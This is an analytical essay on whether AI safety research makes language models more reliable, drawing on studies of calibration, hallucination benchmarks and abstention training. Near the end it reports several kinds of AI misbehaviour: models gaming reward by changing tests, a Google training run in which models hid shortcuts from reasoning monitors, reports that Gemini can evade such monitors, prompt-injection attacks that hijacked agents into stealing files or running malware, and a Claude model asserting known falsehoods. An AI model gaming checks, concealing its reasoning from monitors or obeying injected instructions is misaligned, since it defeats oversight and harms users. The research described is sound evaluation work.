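The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the model's stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A model that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. One that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a much better score because it gets more answers right. For a model that always states the same confidence, the score splits into two parts:

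Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the first part measures calibration. RMS calibration error is the square root of that part, which is averaged over confidence levels if the model states more than one. Suppose a third model is right 90% of the time but its stated confidence is always 60%. Its calibration error is large, at 0.3, yet its Brier score is 0.18, which is better than the perfectly calibrated model's 0.24. A seller could therefore use Brier scores to advertise it as the better calibrated of the two.

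Calibration in the strict sense therefore still required dedicated work in 2024, which leaves room for safety research to add value. But the training that turns a raw model into a chat model made calibration worse, raising RMS calibration error by 11.5% on average. That training often includes RLHF, so the most successful product of safety research may have reduced the calibration that customers would pay for.

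### Accuracy has improved faster than reliability

Those models are now far out of date. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied a similar question about AI agents, though they did not repeat the 2024 calculation. They tested 15 much newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that require browsing the web and handling files. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks that earlier checking had found free of errors.

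They defined twelve metrics, borrowing ideas from aviation, nuclear power and car safety. Four measure whether an agent gets the same results, takes the same steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task. Three measure how well it copes with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Another three compare its stated confidence with its success. The last two measure how often it breaks a rule, for example by refunding too much money, and how much harm that does.

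The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that solves a task nine times in ten scores 0.64. One that solves it half the time scores 0, because nobody can predict whether its next attempt will succeed. One that never solves it scores 1, because it fails every time. Suppose two agents each succeed on 60% of all attempts. The first always solves the same 60% of tasks and fails the rest, so it scores 1 and its owner can learn which jobs to give it. The second solves every task 60% of the time, so it scores 0.04 and its owner has to check everything.

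Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, even though the researchers had turned off the usual source of randomness where they could. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with faulty tools, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

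The reliability measure could bias the comparison in either direction. The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and the predictability part is 1 minus the Brier score. By the arithmetic above, an agent that stayed perfectly calibrated while its accuracy rose from 60% to 90% would gain 0.15 on predictability and 0.05 overall. Some of the small improvement in reliability may therefore just reflect higher accuracy. The consistency score, however, can understate improvement. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its consistency score on that task falls from 1 to 0, even though customers would prefer the newer version.

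Rabanser and colleagues address the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model with perfect accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but reply that today's agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder ones. Still, once a model gets a particular task right practically every time, a buyer has no reason to pay extra for reliability on it.

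Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. The researchers suspect that developers trained for it deliberately, but they can't confirm this because the companies keep their training secret. *Discrimination*, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Model C in the earlier example was valuable because it marked the answers most likely to be wrong, which requires discrimination as well as calibration.

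The three developers' models were similar in overall reliability, and the researchers conclude that the whole industry is on a plateau. That counts against Anthropic's claim that safety testing makes Claude "uniquely suited" to sensitive work. The exception was calibration, where Claude models were generally the best. Every model was badly overconfident on τ-bench, and only the newer Claude models had begun to improve. Keeping only the answers a model was most confident about produced even a modest gain in accuracy on that benchmark only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. On GAIA, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did well by the same measure.

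This is probably the best evidence from any comparison that Claude has a quality careful buyers should want. OpenAI and Google gave the researchers computing credits and Anthropic did not, so the funding is no reason to suspect bias towards Claude. But the τ-bench result depends on 26 airline tasks and one way of turning the models into agents. The researchers also didn't test the models against deliberate attacks, which an armed force would want to do first.

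### Hallucination rankings

In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses a point for a wrong one and gets nothing if it abstains, and scores are scaled from −100 to 100. The current version, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy.

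Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, with 68% of its answers right. Google's models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Carbon. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, including those it declined to answer or answered only in part. The ranking doesn't yet include the newer Claude Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

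The scoring assumes that a wrong answer costs exactly as much as a right answer gains. In the intelligence office of the earlier example, that means L is 1 and nobody checks anything. From the published figures one can work out how many answers each model gets right and wrong, and then change L:

| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | about 59 | 68 |
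| Wrong answers | about 5 | 22 |
| Value if L = 0.2 | 58 | 64 |
| Value if L = 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Value if L = 4 | 40 | −20 |

Claude is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good. At L = 4, an office that used Claude's answers unchecked would be better off without them. The test measures answers from memory, so the results might be quite different if an office gave either model its own documents. On these figures, though, and contrary to what the marketing suggests, Google's model better suits customers with the most to lose from mistakes, and Anthropic's better suits those who care most about knowledge.

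Anthropic's recent models have also moved towards answering more often. Claude Opus 5 had a hallucination rate of 50%, 14 points higher than its predecessor's, because it answered more often when unsure, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Artificial Analysis (2026) said Claude Fable 5 took the lead on the original version of the benchmark because of its accuracy, not a low hallucination rate. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, had increased accuracy from 65.4% to 67.2%, but also hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%.

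That last increase sounds worse than it was. Fable 5 gave about 220 wrong answers per 1,000 questions and Fable 5.1 about 238. The rate rose by nine points partly because Fable 5.1 also answered more questions correctly, which left fewer to get wrong. The two models tied on the benchmark's net score. If a wrong answer had lost four times as many points as a right one gained, Fable 5 would have scored about −23 and Fable 5.1 about −28, so neither would have been worth using unchecked.

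OpenAI's hallucination rate fell in a single generation from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose 4 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). This suggests that a developer can reduce hallucination without giving up knowledge. It also shows how quickly a rival can catch up, since OpenAI had been far behind Anthropic on this measure and was ahead of Fable 5.1 within days of that model's release. The figures don't show whether the improvement came from safety research or ordinary product work.

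Earlier in 2026, Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate on an Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 17%. Its developer, xAI, is not widely known for its safety research. By September, a small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%, on the version of the leaderboard published at that time. It would be a mistake to rely on MiniCPM5-1B because of that result alone. A model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero, so the rate means little without accuracy.

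Developers have a reason to compete on reducing hallucination, but the reward is small. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how Artificial Analysis added the benchmark to its widely quoted Intelligence Index when it dropped older tests of general knowledge, mathematics and coding. In Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on these questions makes up 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination 5%, so a cut as large as OpenAI's would add about two points out of 100. A developer who cared only about the index score would gain twice as much from each percentage point of accuracy as from each percentage point cut from the hallucination rate.

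The order is different on HalluHard, a harder test from researchers in Switzerland and Germany. It has 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-ups. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 30% of cases when it could search the web, and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 38.2%. Without search, GPT-5.2 did better, at 53.8% against about 60% for Claude. Which model does better on this test therefore depends on web access, which a classified network may not allow.

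HalluHard also supports the view that much of the improvement comes with scale. Among Claude models, the hallucination rate fell from 79.5% for the small Haiku to 65.6% for the mid-sized Sonnet and 60% for Opus, the largest. Web search, an ordinary product feature, then halved the rate for Opus, though it was much better at preventing made-up references than unsupported claims about real ones. On research questions, references that did not exist fell from 38.6% to 7%, while claims that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, so a user who checks only that the source exists will miss most of the remaining errors.

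Safeguards make Claude's scores harder to interpret. When a question to Fable 5 set off its safety filters, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Artificial Analysis noted that this happened on 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions, so the published score blends two models. Another testing company, Vals AI, published one set of Fable 5 scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted each refusal as a failure, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. It found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. For customers in those fields, the scores that count refusals as failures are the relevant ones.

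Safeguards can also differ between products built on the same model. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) warn that much of the protection in a company's own app may be missing when outside developers use the model directly. Researchers have published almost nothing on how well those developers replace that protection.

### Who does the safety research

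Testing whether safety research improves reliability also requires knowing how much of it each developer does. Strauss and colleagues found 383 papers on safety and reliability with authors at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They divided credit for joint papers among institutions by number of authors. On that count, Google DeepMind published more safety papers than any of six leading American universities. Anthropic published only 62 papers on generative AI of any kind, compared with 969 from Google DeepMind.

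However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the universities. Someone who wants to show that safety research produces reliable models can therefore count papers and point to Gemini's low hallucination rate, or count citations and point to Claude's good calibration. Both arguments are weak because the person making them can choose the measure after seeing the results.

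The counts also have large gaps. They omit the main InstructGPT paper, which has about 13,000 citations and is the best-known case of safety research improving a product. Companies do not publish some of their research, and Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Only about 24 of some 1,527 company papers mentioned hallucinations, coding errors or factual mistakes in the title or abstract, so few were plainly about the kind of reliability that companies sell. However, alignment work can reduce such errors without mentioning them.

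Even with better counts, there would be too few developers to compare. Rankings of three companies by safety research and by reliability would match by chance one time in six. The companies' models also differ in size, in training data and in how readily they have been trained to answer. Scores for a single model vary with its settings too. Fable 5.1 scored between 58 and 66 on the Intelligence Index that Artificial Analysis used in early September, depending on the effort level the user chose. At full effort it led OpenAI's best model at the time by 5 points, less than the 8-point gap between its own lowest and highest settings.

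## Experiments on reducing hallucination

Experiments can measure the effect of a single change to a model, whereas comparisons between developers can't separate safety research from the other differences between their models. Several teams have run such experiments on hallucination, counting a model's errors before and after the change. Most of their methods reduce errors, but some also lose many correct answers, and it is often unclear whether the work counts as safety research.

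### Why models invent facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models hallucinate because they can't learn rare facts from patterns and because most tests give them no credit for admitting they don't know. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

Hallucination starts in pretraining, when a model learns to predict ordinary text. With enough examples, a model learns to spell because spelling follows patterns, but it has no pattern from which to work out a person's birthday. If the birthday appears in the training text only once, in an obituary, or not at all, the model learns what a sentence about a birthday looks like but not which date belongs in it, so it fills in a plausible one. Kalai and colleagues asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong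 date each time.

Their proof compares writing true statements with sorting true statements from false ones. Suppose the sorter gets a mixture, half true statements and half random errors. Any language model can do this job if one counts a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The two error rates are then related:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

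V is the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible false ones. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so V/E is tiny. δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text, and pretraining pushes it towards zero. If the sorter can do no better than chance, its error rate is 50%, and nearly everything the model writes on the subject will be false, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

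For facts without a pattern, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because the training text repeats them many times. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once to estimate how much remains unseen. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others.

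Other hallucinations come from a weakness in the model, and better models fix these, although reasoning cannot supply a birthday that was missing from the training data. DeepSeek-V3 processes "DEEPSEEK" in chunks of several letters, and in ten trials it counted two or three Ds in the word. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

The proof applies only to models fresh from pretraining. A finished model can say "I don't know", and this may not take much intelligence. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the research, points out that a small model that knows no Māori can simply say so, while a model that knows some has to judge how confident it is in its answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* provides some evidence for this. The study gave 57 models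 200 made-up species names and let them answer "NA". The models invented answers for between 0.5% and 92% of the names. The lowest rate came from gpt-5-nano, a small model, while the full GPT-5 invented answers for 2.5%. However, the highest rate also came from a small model, and a model that answered "NA" to everything would have had a perfect score on this test.

### Tests that reward guessing

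Later training could teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know. But developers choose between versions of a model partly by test scores, and most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Guessing can therefore only help a model's score, since even a random guess at a birthday has a one in 365 chance of earning a point. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining.

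OpenAI compared two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, with 24% right, 75% wrong and 1% abstentions. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question, and to score answers accordingly:

- a correct answer earns 1
- "I don't know" earns 0
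- a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t)

If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p − t, so the model should answer only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3. With an 80% chance of being right, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the model should answer. With a 70% chance, it is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty of 3 as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above 67%.) The penalty is the same quantity as L in the intelligence office example, so an office with L = 4 wants only answers that are more than 80% likely to be right.

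With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −201 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini −56. A model that never answered would score higher than both. This scoring is a little unfair because nobody had told either model about a penalty.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested whether scoring affects which methods a developer would adopt. They used a simple check on four leading models of late 2025. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. One can work out the share of wrong answers from the scores they published for 4,326 SimpleQA questions:

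| Model | Right answers, without and with the check | Wrong answers, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check lowered accuracy in every case, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it, but almost any high-stakes user would accept the loss. With the check, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones, which is an improvement if a wrong answer does at least a quarter as much harm as a right one does good. For Gemini, which had the worst trade-off, the harm has to be about half as large as the good.

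When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested, from 0 to 9. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.) Stating the rule also helped without the check. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22. At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models without the check were still overconfident and scored below zero, even though the question stated the penalty for an error.

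Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary users rarely say how confident they want a model to be. But an agency could specify this in its standing instructions, and could run the agreement check on any developer's model by calling it three times instead of once. The agency would get a more reliable system without any developer gaining an advantage. OpenAI says its work on hallucination aims to make AI "more useful and reliable", an aim that either a safety team or a product team could have.

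### InstructGPT and the cost to calibration

RLHF has a much better claim to be safety research. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT as a project of OpenAI's Alignment team. The project aimed to make GPT-3 follow users' intentions, tell the truth and avoid harm, instead of just predicting text.

About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to train the model further with RLHF. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the project was product work as well as safety research.

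On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only the supplied text, GPT-3 invented information 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to those from the full-sized GPT-3.

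The training also made the model worse at some reading-comprehension, common-sense and translation tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, and greatly reduced it by mixing some of the original text-prediction training back in. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers just as strongly after this change.

Ouyang and colleagues also partly answer the objection that a raw language model is too easy to beat. They trained versions of GPT-3 on two large public collections of tasks with written instructions. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to a common baseline 73% of the time, but preferred the models trained on the public collections only 27% and 30% of the time. Training a model to follow just any instructions was therefore not enough to please customers. However, this comparison measured preference, and the fall in hallucination from 41% to 21% is still relative to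 raw GPT-3. The example answers may also have contributed as much to that fall as the rankings did.

InstructGPT is still the best evidence that safety research can produce a technique customers want. The "safety research" label matters here because its developers were trying to solve a safety problem. The label matters less if a product team would soon have done the same work, and one might well have, since OpenAI was accumulating customers' prompts.

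The same kind of training can damage calibration. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning, according to an OpenAI chart that Kalai and colleagues reprint. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that this happens even when accuracy improves, because developers measure accuracy but generally not calibration. Ren and colleagues found the same pattern across chat models in 2024.

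Some of chat models' overconfidence may come from the conversation format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that chat models are overconfident when they assess their own answers, and less confident in the same answer when it comes from the user. An analyst who gets an answer and then asks the model how sure it is may therefore get an inflated estimate. The paper offers a remedy that needs no retraining.

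Training on problems with checkable answers, the usual way to improve models at mathematics and coding, makes overconfidence worse too. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy on mathematics tests. Before training, the gap exceeded 0.3 in every model, equivalent to being 90% confident but right less than 60% of the time, and models became even more confident during training. Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used a model's own confidence in the words it generated as the reward. This improved calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice tests without reducing accuracy, and poorly calibrated models also became more accurate.

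Kalai and colleagues say that a model which never hallucinates must be poorly calibrated. This seems to contradict all this, but they mean calibrated as a predictor of text. A model that says "I don't know" far more often than people write it predicts human writing badly, but it can still report its confidence accurately, which is the only kind of calibration a buyer cares about.

### Training models to abstain

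Developers can build the scoring rule into training. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers usually gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a wrong guess scores no worse than abstaining. If abstaining earns 0.6 instead, the model scores highest on average by answering only when it is more than 60% likely to be right.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models and question sets with different rewards for abstaining. The size of the reward controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. This agrees with *Honesty over Accuracy*, in which each model did best on tests where the penalty was close to the one used in its training.

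R-Tuning, an earlier method, trains a model on examples labelled "I don't know". *TruthRL* (2025) compared it with reinforcement learning and found that R-Tuning reduced hallucination, but models trained with it answered substantially fewer questions. *TIAR* (2026) cites an experiment in which separate rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions cut hallucination by 19.1%. A buyer would also need to know how many right answers the model stopped giving.

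TruthRL trains a model to say that it doesn't know, whereas calibration methods have it answer every question and attach a confidence score. In the intelligence office, answers with scores were slightly more useful than refusals because an analyst could check them, but a drone operator with three seconds to decide might prefer no answer.

It is hard to say whether abstention training is safety research, and the reward works the same whatever the developer's motive. A bank's supplier who wanted fewer complaints would train the model the same way. The buyer has no reason to care whether the training counts as safety research. But if product teams would have done the work anyway, the results don't show that a safety budget pays for itself.

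### Reading a model's internal activity

A different approach uses interpretability to catch false statements by examining the model's internal activity as it writes. Researchers train a *probe*, a small program that reads this activity and estimates whether some property is present. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained probes on about 25,000 labelled samples to classify particular details in an answer as supported or invented. It tested them on 2,000 requests for long answers, and on medical questions and mathematics that were not in the training data.

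Goodfire, an interpretability company, used such probes to train the model itself. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) worked with Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google. They had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, search the web and mark the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or false. They trained one probe to find claims and another to estimate whether each was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, withdraw or correct it. Further probes scored the withdrawals and corrections, and reinforcement learning rewarded Gemma for the better ones.

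The complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original Gemma. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided, and another 13 came from the repairs themselves. The other 35 came from inserting repairs into an answer while Gemma was still writing it, which seems to have made it more careful in the rest of the answer. The original model, with no extra training, hallucinated roughly 31% less when the team gave it the same alarms and inserted its repairs. The monitoring system can therefore produce about half of the full reduction without the extra training, and a customer who received the trained model without that system would get a reduction of only 10%.

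The trained model was only slightly less useful. It made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it hadn't simply learned to say less. With repairs inserted, the number fell to 59.1. The largest change on ten standard tests was a fall from 69.2% to 67.2% on a broad exam. When Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers without repairs, it picked the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, which is practically a tie.

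Of every 100 false claims the trained model made, the probes caught 56. Gemma then corrected about 12 and properly withdrew about 20, which still left about 68 in place. These figures depend heavily on Gemini, which labelled the training data and graded the final results, though the team checked many of its verdicts by hand.

One comparison isolates what interpretability added. Prasad and colleagues had the original Gemma write 256 possible repairs for each error, then picked the best either with the probes or by asking Gemma to rate them from 1 to 10. The repairs picked by the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's internal activity evidently contained information about its errors that its ratings didn't reflect. Scoring the first 300 steps of training with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

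Many safety researchers would be uneasy about this method because a model trained against a detector may learn to evade it. The team guarded against this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, and found that Gemma learned the intended behaviour instead. They acknowledge that more training could change this result. A buyer would then have an unreliable model that its own monitor rated as reliable.

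Goodfire's work is both interpretability research and product engineering. Dario Amodei said that interpretability had no commercial value for about four years. If a company can now use it to reduce false statements at low cost, years of research that no product team would have paid for have begun to produce something useful. But this is one experiment on a small model. The method may also be harder to copy than an agreement check, because customers of Claude or GPT can't read the model's internal activity and would have to get such a monitor from the developer.

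### The setback with reasoning models

In April 2025, hallucination went up. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, models that reason at length before they answer, and published a *system card*, a developer's report on its tests of a new model. One test was PersonQA, which OpenAI describes as questions about people, with answers from publicly available facts. The blogger Willison (2025) quotes the results:

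| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (the predecessor) | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI's explanation was that o3 made more claims overall, and therefore more right ones and more wrong ones. If both columns are shares of the same questions, o1 gave neither a right nor an invented answer to 37% of them, and o3 to only 8%. On that reading, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions than o1. For a user who can't check any answers, that is an improvement only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 0.7 times the benefit of a right one. The smaller o4-mini gave fewer right answers and more wrong ones than o1. Willison doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines, because OpenAI had published so little about the test.

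Other researchers have found the same thing in more controlled conditions. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports much higher hallucination rates on three benchmarks after large-scale training with reinforcement learning or on long written reasoning. The researchers examined 200 samples from one benchmark and traced most errors to a wrong step in the reasoning. They suspect the training is at fault because it rewards a correct final answer and ignores how the model reached it. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tested pairs of models that use software tools. In every pair, the version with enhanced reasoning, or with its "thinking" mode switched on, hallucinated more than the ordinary one.

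Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily cause hallucination. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks a model's statements against an artificial world whose facts are known. In its tests, GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was 4.8% without reasoning and between 4.8% and 5.0% at three levels of reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to about 8% with it, mostly because the model did worse on questions about cause and effect. *PhantomBench* (2026) also found that reasoning models hallucinate more than others, but the open model GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium effort than at low.

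The training is a more likely cause than the amount of thinking, but researchers disagree about which part of the training is responsible. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites one study in which reinforcement learning reduced hallucination if the model had first learned from worked examples, and another in which it often increased hallucination even then. Some models became less dependable on facts as developers trained them to reason better. This counts against the view that ordinary progress will make models reliable by itself, and it leaves a problem for reliability research to fix.

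OpenAI's later system cards mostly report improvement. According to CCStartup's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025), 9.6% of GPT-5's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% for the older GPT-4o, and GPT-5 gave 44% fewer responses with a major factual error. Aigazine reports that, on prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, 7.3% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses had a major error, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. An AI model with web access did the grading.

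Results are worse on harder questions. GPT-5.5 set a record on the AA-Omniscience benchmark in April 2026 with 57% accuracy, but according to Live in the Future, when it didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer nearly nine times in ten, or on over a third of all the questions. OpenAI's models seem to have become quite dependable on everyday questions while still giving made-up answers about obscure facts, which intelligence analysts regularly need for their work.

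Anthropic advertises dependability, but its system cards record both improvements and regressions. In June 2026 it called hallucination "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. In September it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on questions it had to answer from memory, giving more right answers but also more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. Mythos 5.1 was also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low.

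These cards compare whole models, which differ in many ways, so they can't show which technique raised or lowered the hallucination rate. They do hint at whether OpenAI labels reducing hallucination as safety work. By Artificial Analysis' measure, the rate fell further between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra than it did in most of the experiments. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven points that it calls the most important things to know about the safety of the launch, and these include cyberattacks, jailbreaks, prompt injections and monitoring but not hallucination.

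## Experiments on failure analysis and adversarial inputs

Even without lowering a model's error rate, a developer can make it more dependable by finding out how it fails and telling users what to check. Aircraft and reactor engineers have worked this way for decades, and *red teams*, who attack AI models to find their weaknesses, have borrowed much of the method.

### How failure analysis works

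In failure analysis, engineers list the ways a system can fail, estimate how often each failure happens and how much harm it does, fix the worst ones and test again. In a common version, failure mode and effects analysis, they rate each failure from 1 to 10 for frequency, severity and how hard it is to notice in time, then multiply the three ratings. A brake that squeals before it fails therefore scores lower than one that fails equally often without warning.

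The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, did something similar with agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes five prompt injections with different aims, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. The injections succeeded 57% of the time on average, but that average is not much use to a buyer because it ignores how much harm each attack does. Suppose the email attack works 90% of the time and does 1 unit of harm, while the ransom attack works 5% of the time and does 1,000. The expected harm is 0.9 for the email and 50 for the ransom, so the developer should work on the rarer failure first. In CAISI's actual results, one of the most worrying attacks was getting the agent to download and run a malicious program,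 because this worked often and could lead to many other attacks.

The last step, testing again, is easy to do badly. This version of Claude resisted known attacks much better than the previous one, and the strongest known attack succeeded only 11% of the time on one set of office tasks. Then red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute designed attacks for the new model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time. When CAISI tried each of the five injections 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. A buyer should therefore ask whether the developer's retest used new attacks, and how many tries the attackers had.

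### A penalty that hid cheating

A training accident at Google shows how a remedy can make a failure harder to see. The failure was *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to repair a program might change the test so that the broken program passes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer and often mention such shortcuts there, so developers run monitors that read the reasoning and flag them.

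*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, which produced no released model, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

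If those signs track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement even though the model was cheating more. On the engineers' scale, the failure had become both more frequent and harder to detect.

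In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the 26% rise, because models often learn to take shortcuts during training anyway.

A buyer risks paying for a monitor that no longer works. At the start of this run, a monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed at least one shortcut in nine, and by the end it would have missed more than one in three. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Google says it avoids training its models directly against its monitors. A developer that didn't know about this failure mode could easily train directly against its monitors in good faith and advertise the drop in suspicious reasoning as a safety gain.

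But developers can only look for failures they have thought of. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because no test for it existed yet. Mowshowitz reads Google's report as showing that Gemini 4 Argon can often evade a monitor that reads its reasoning when it has a motive, though doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks.

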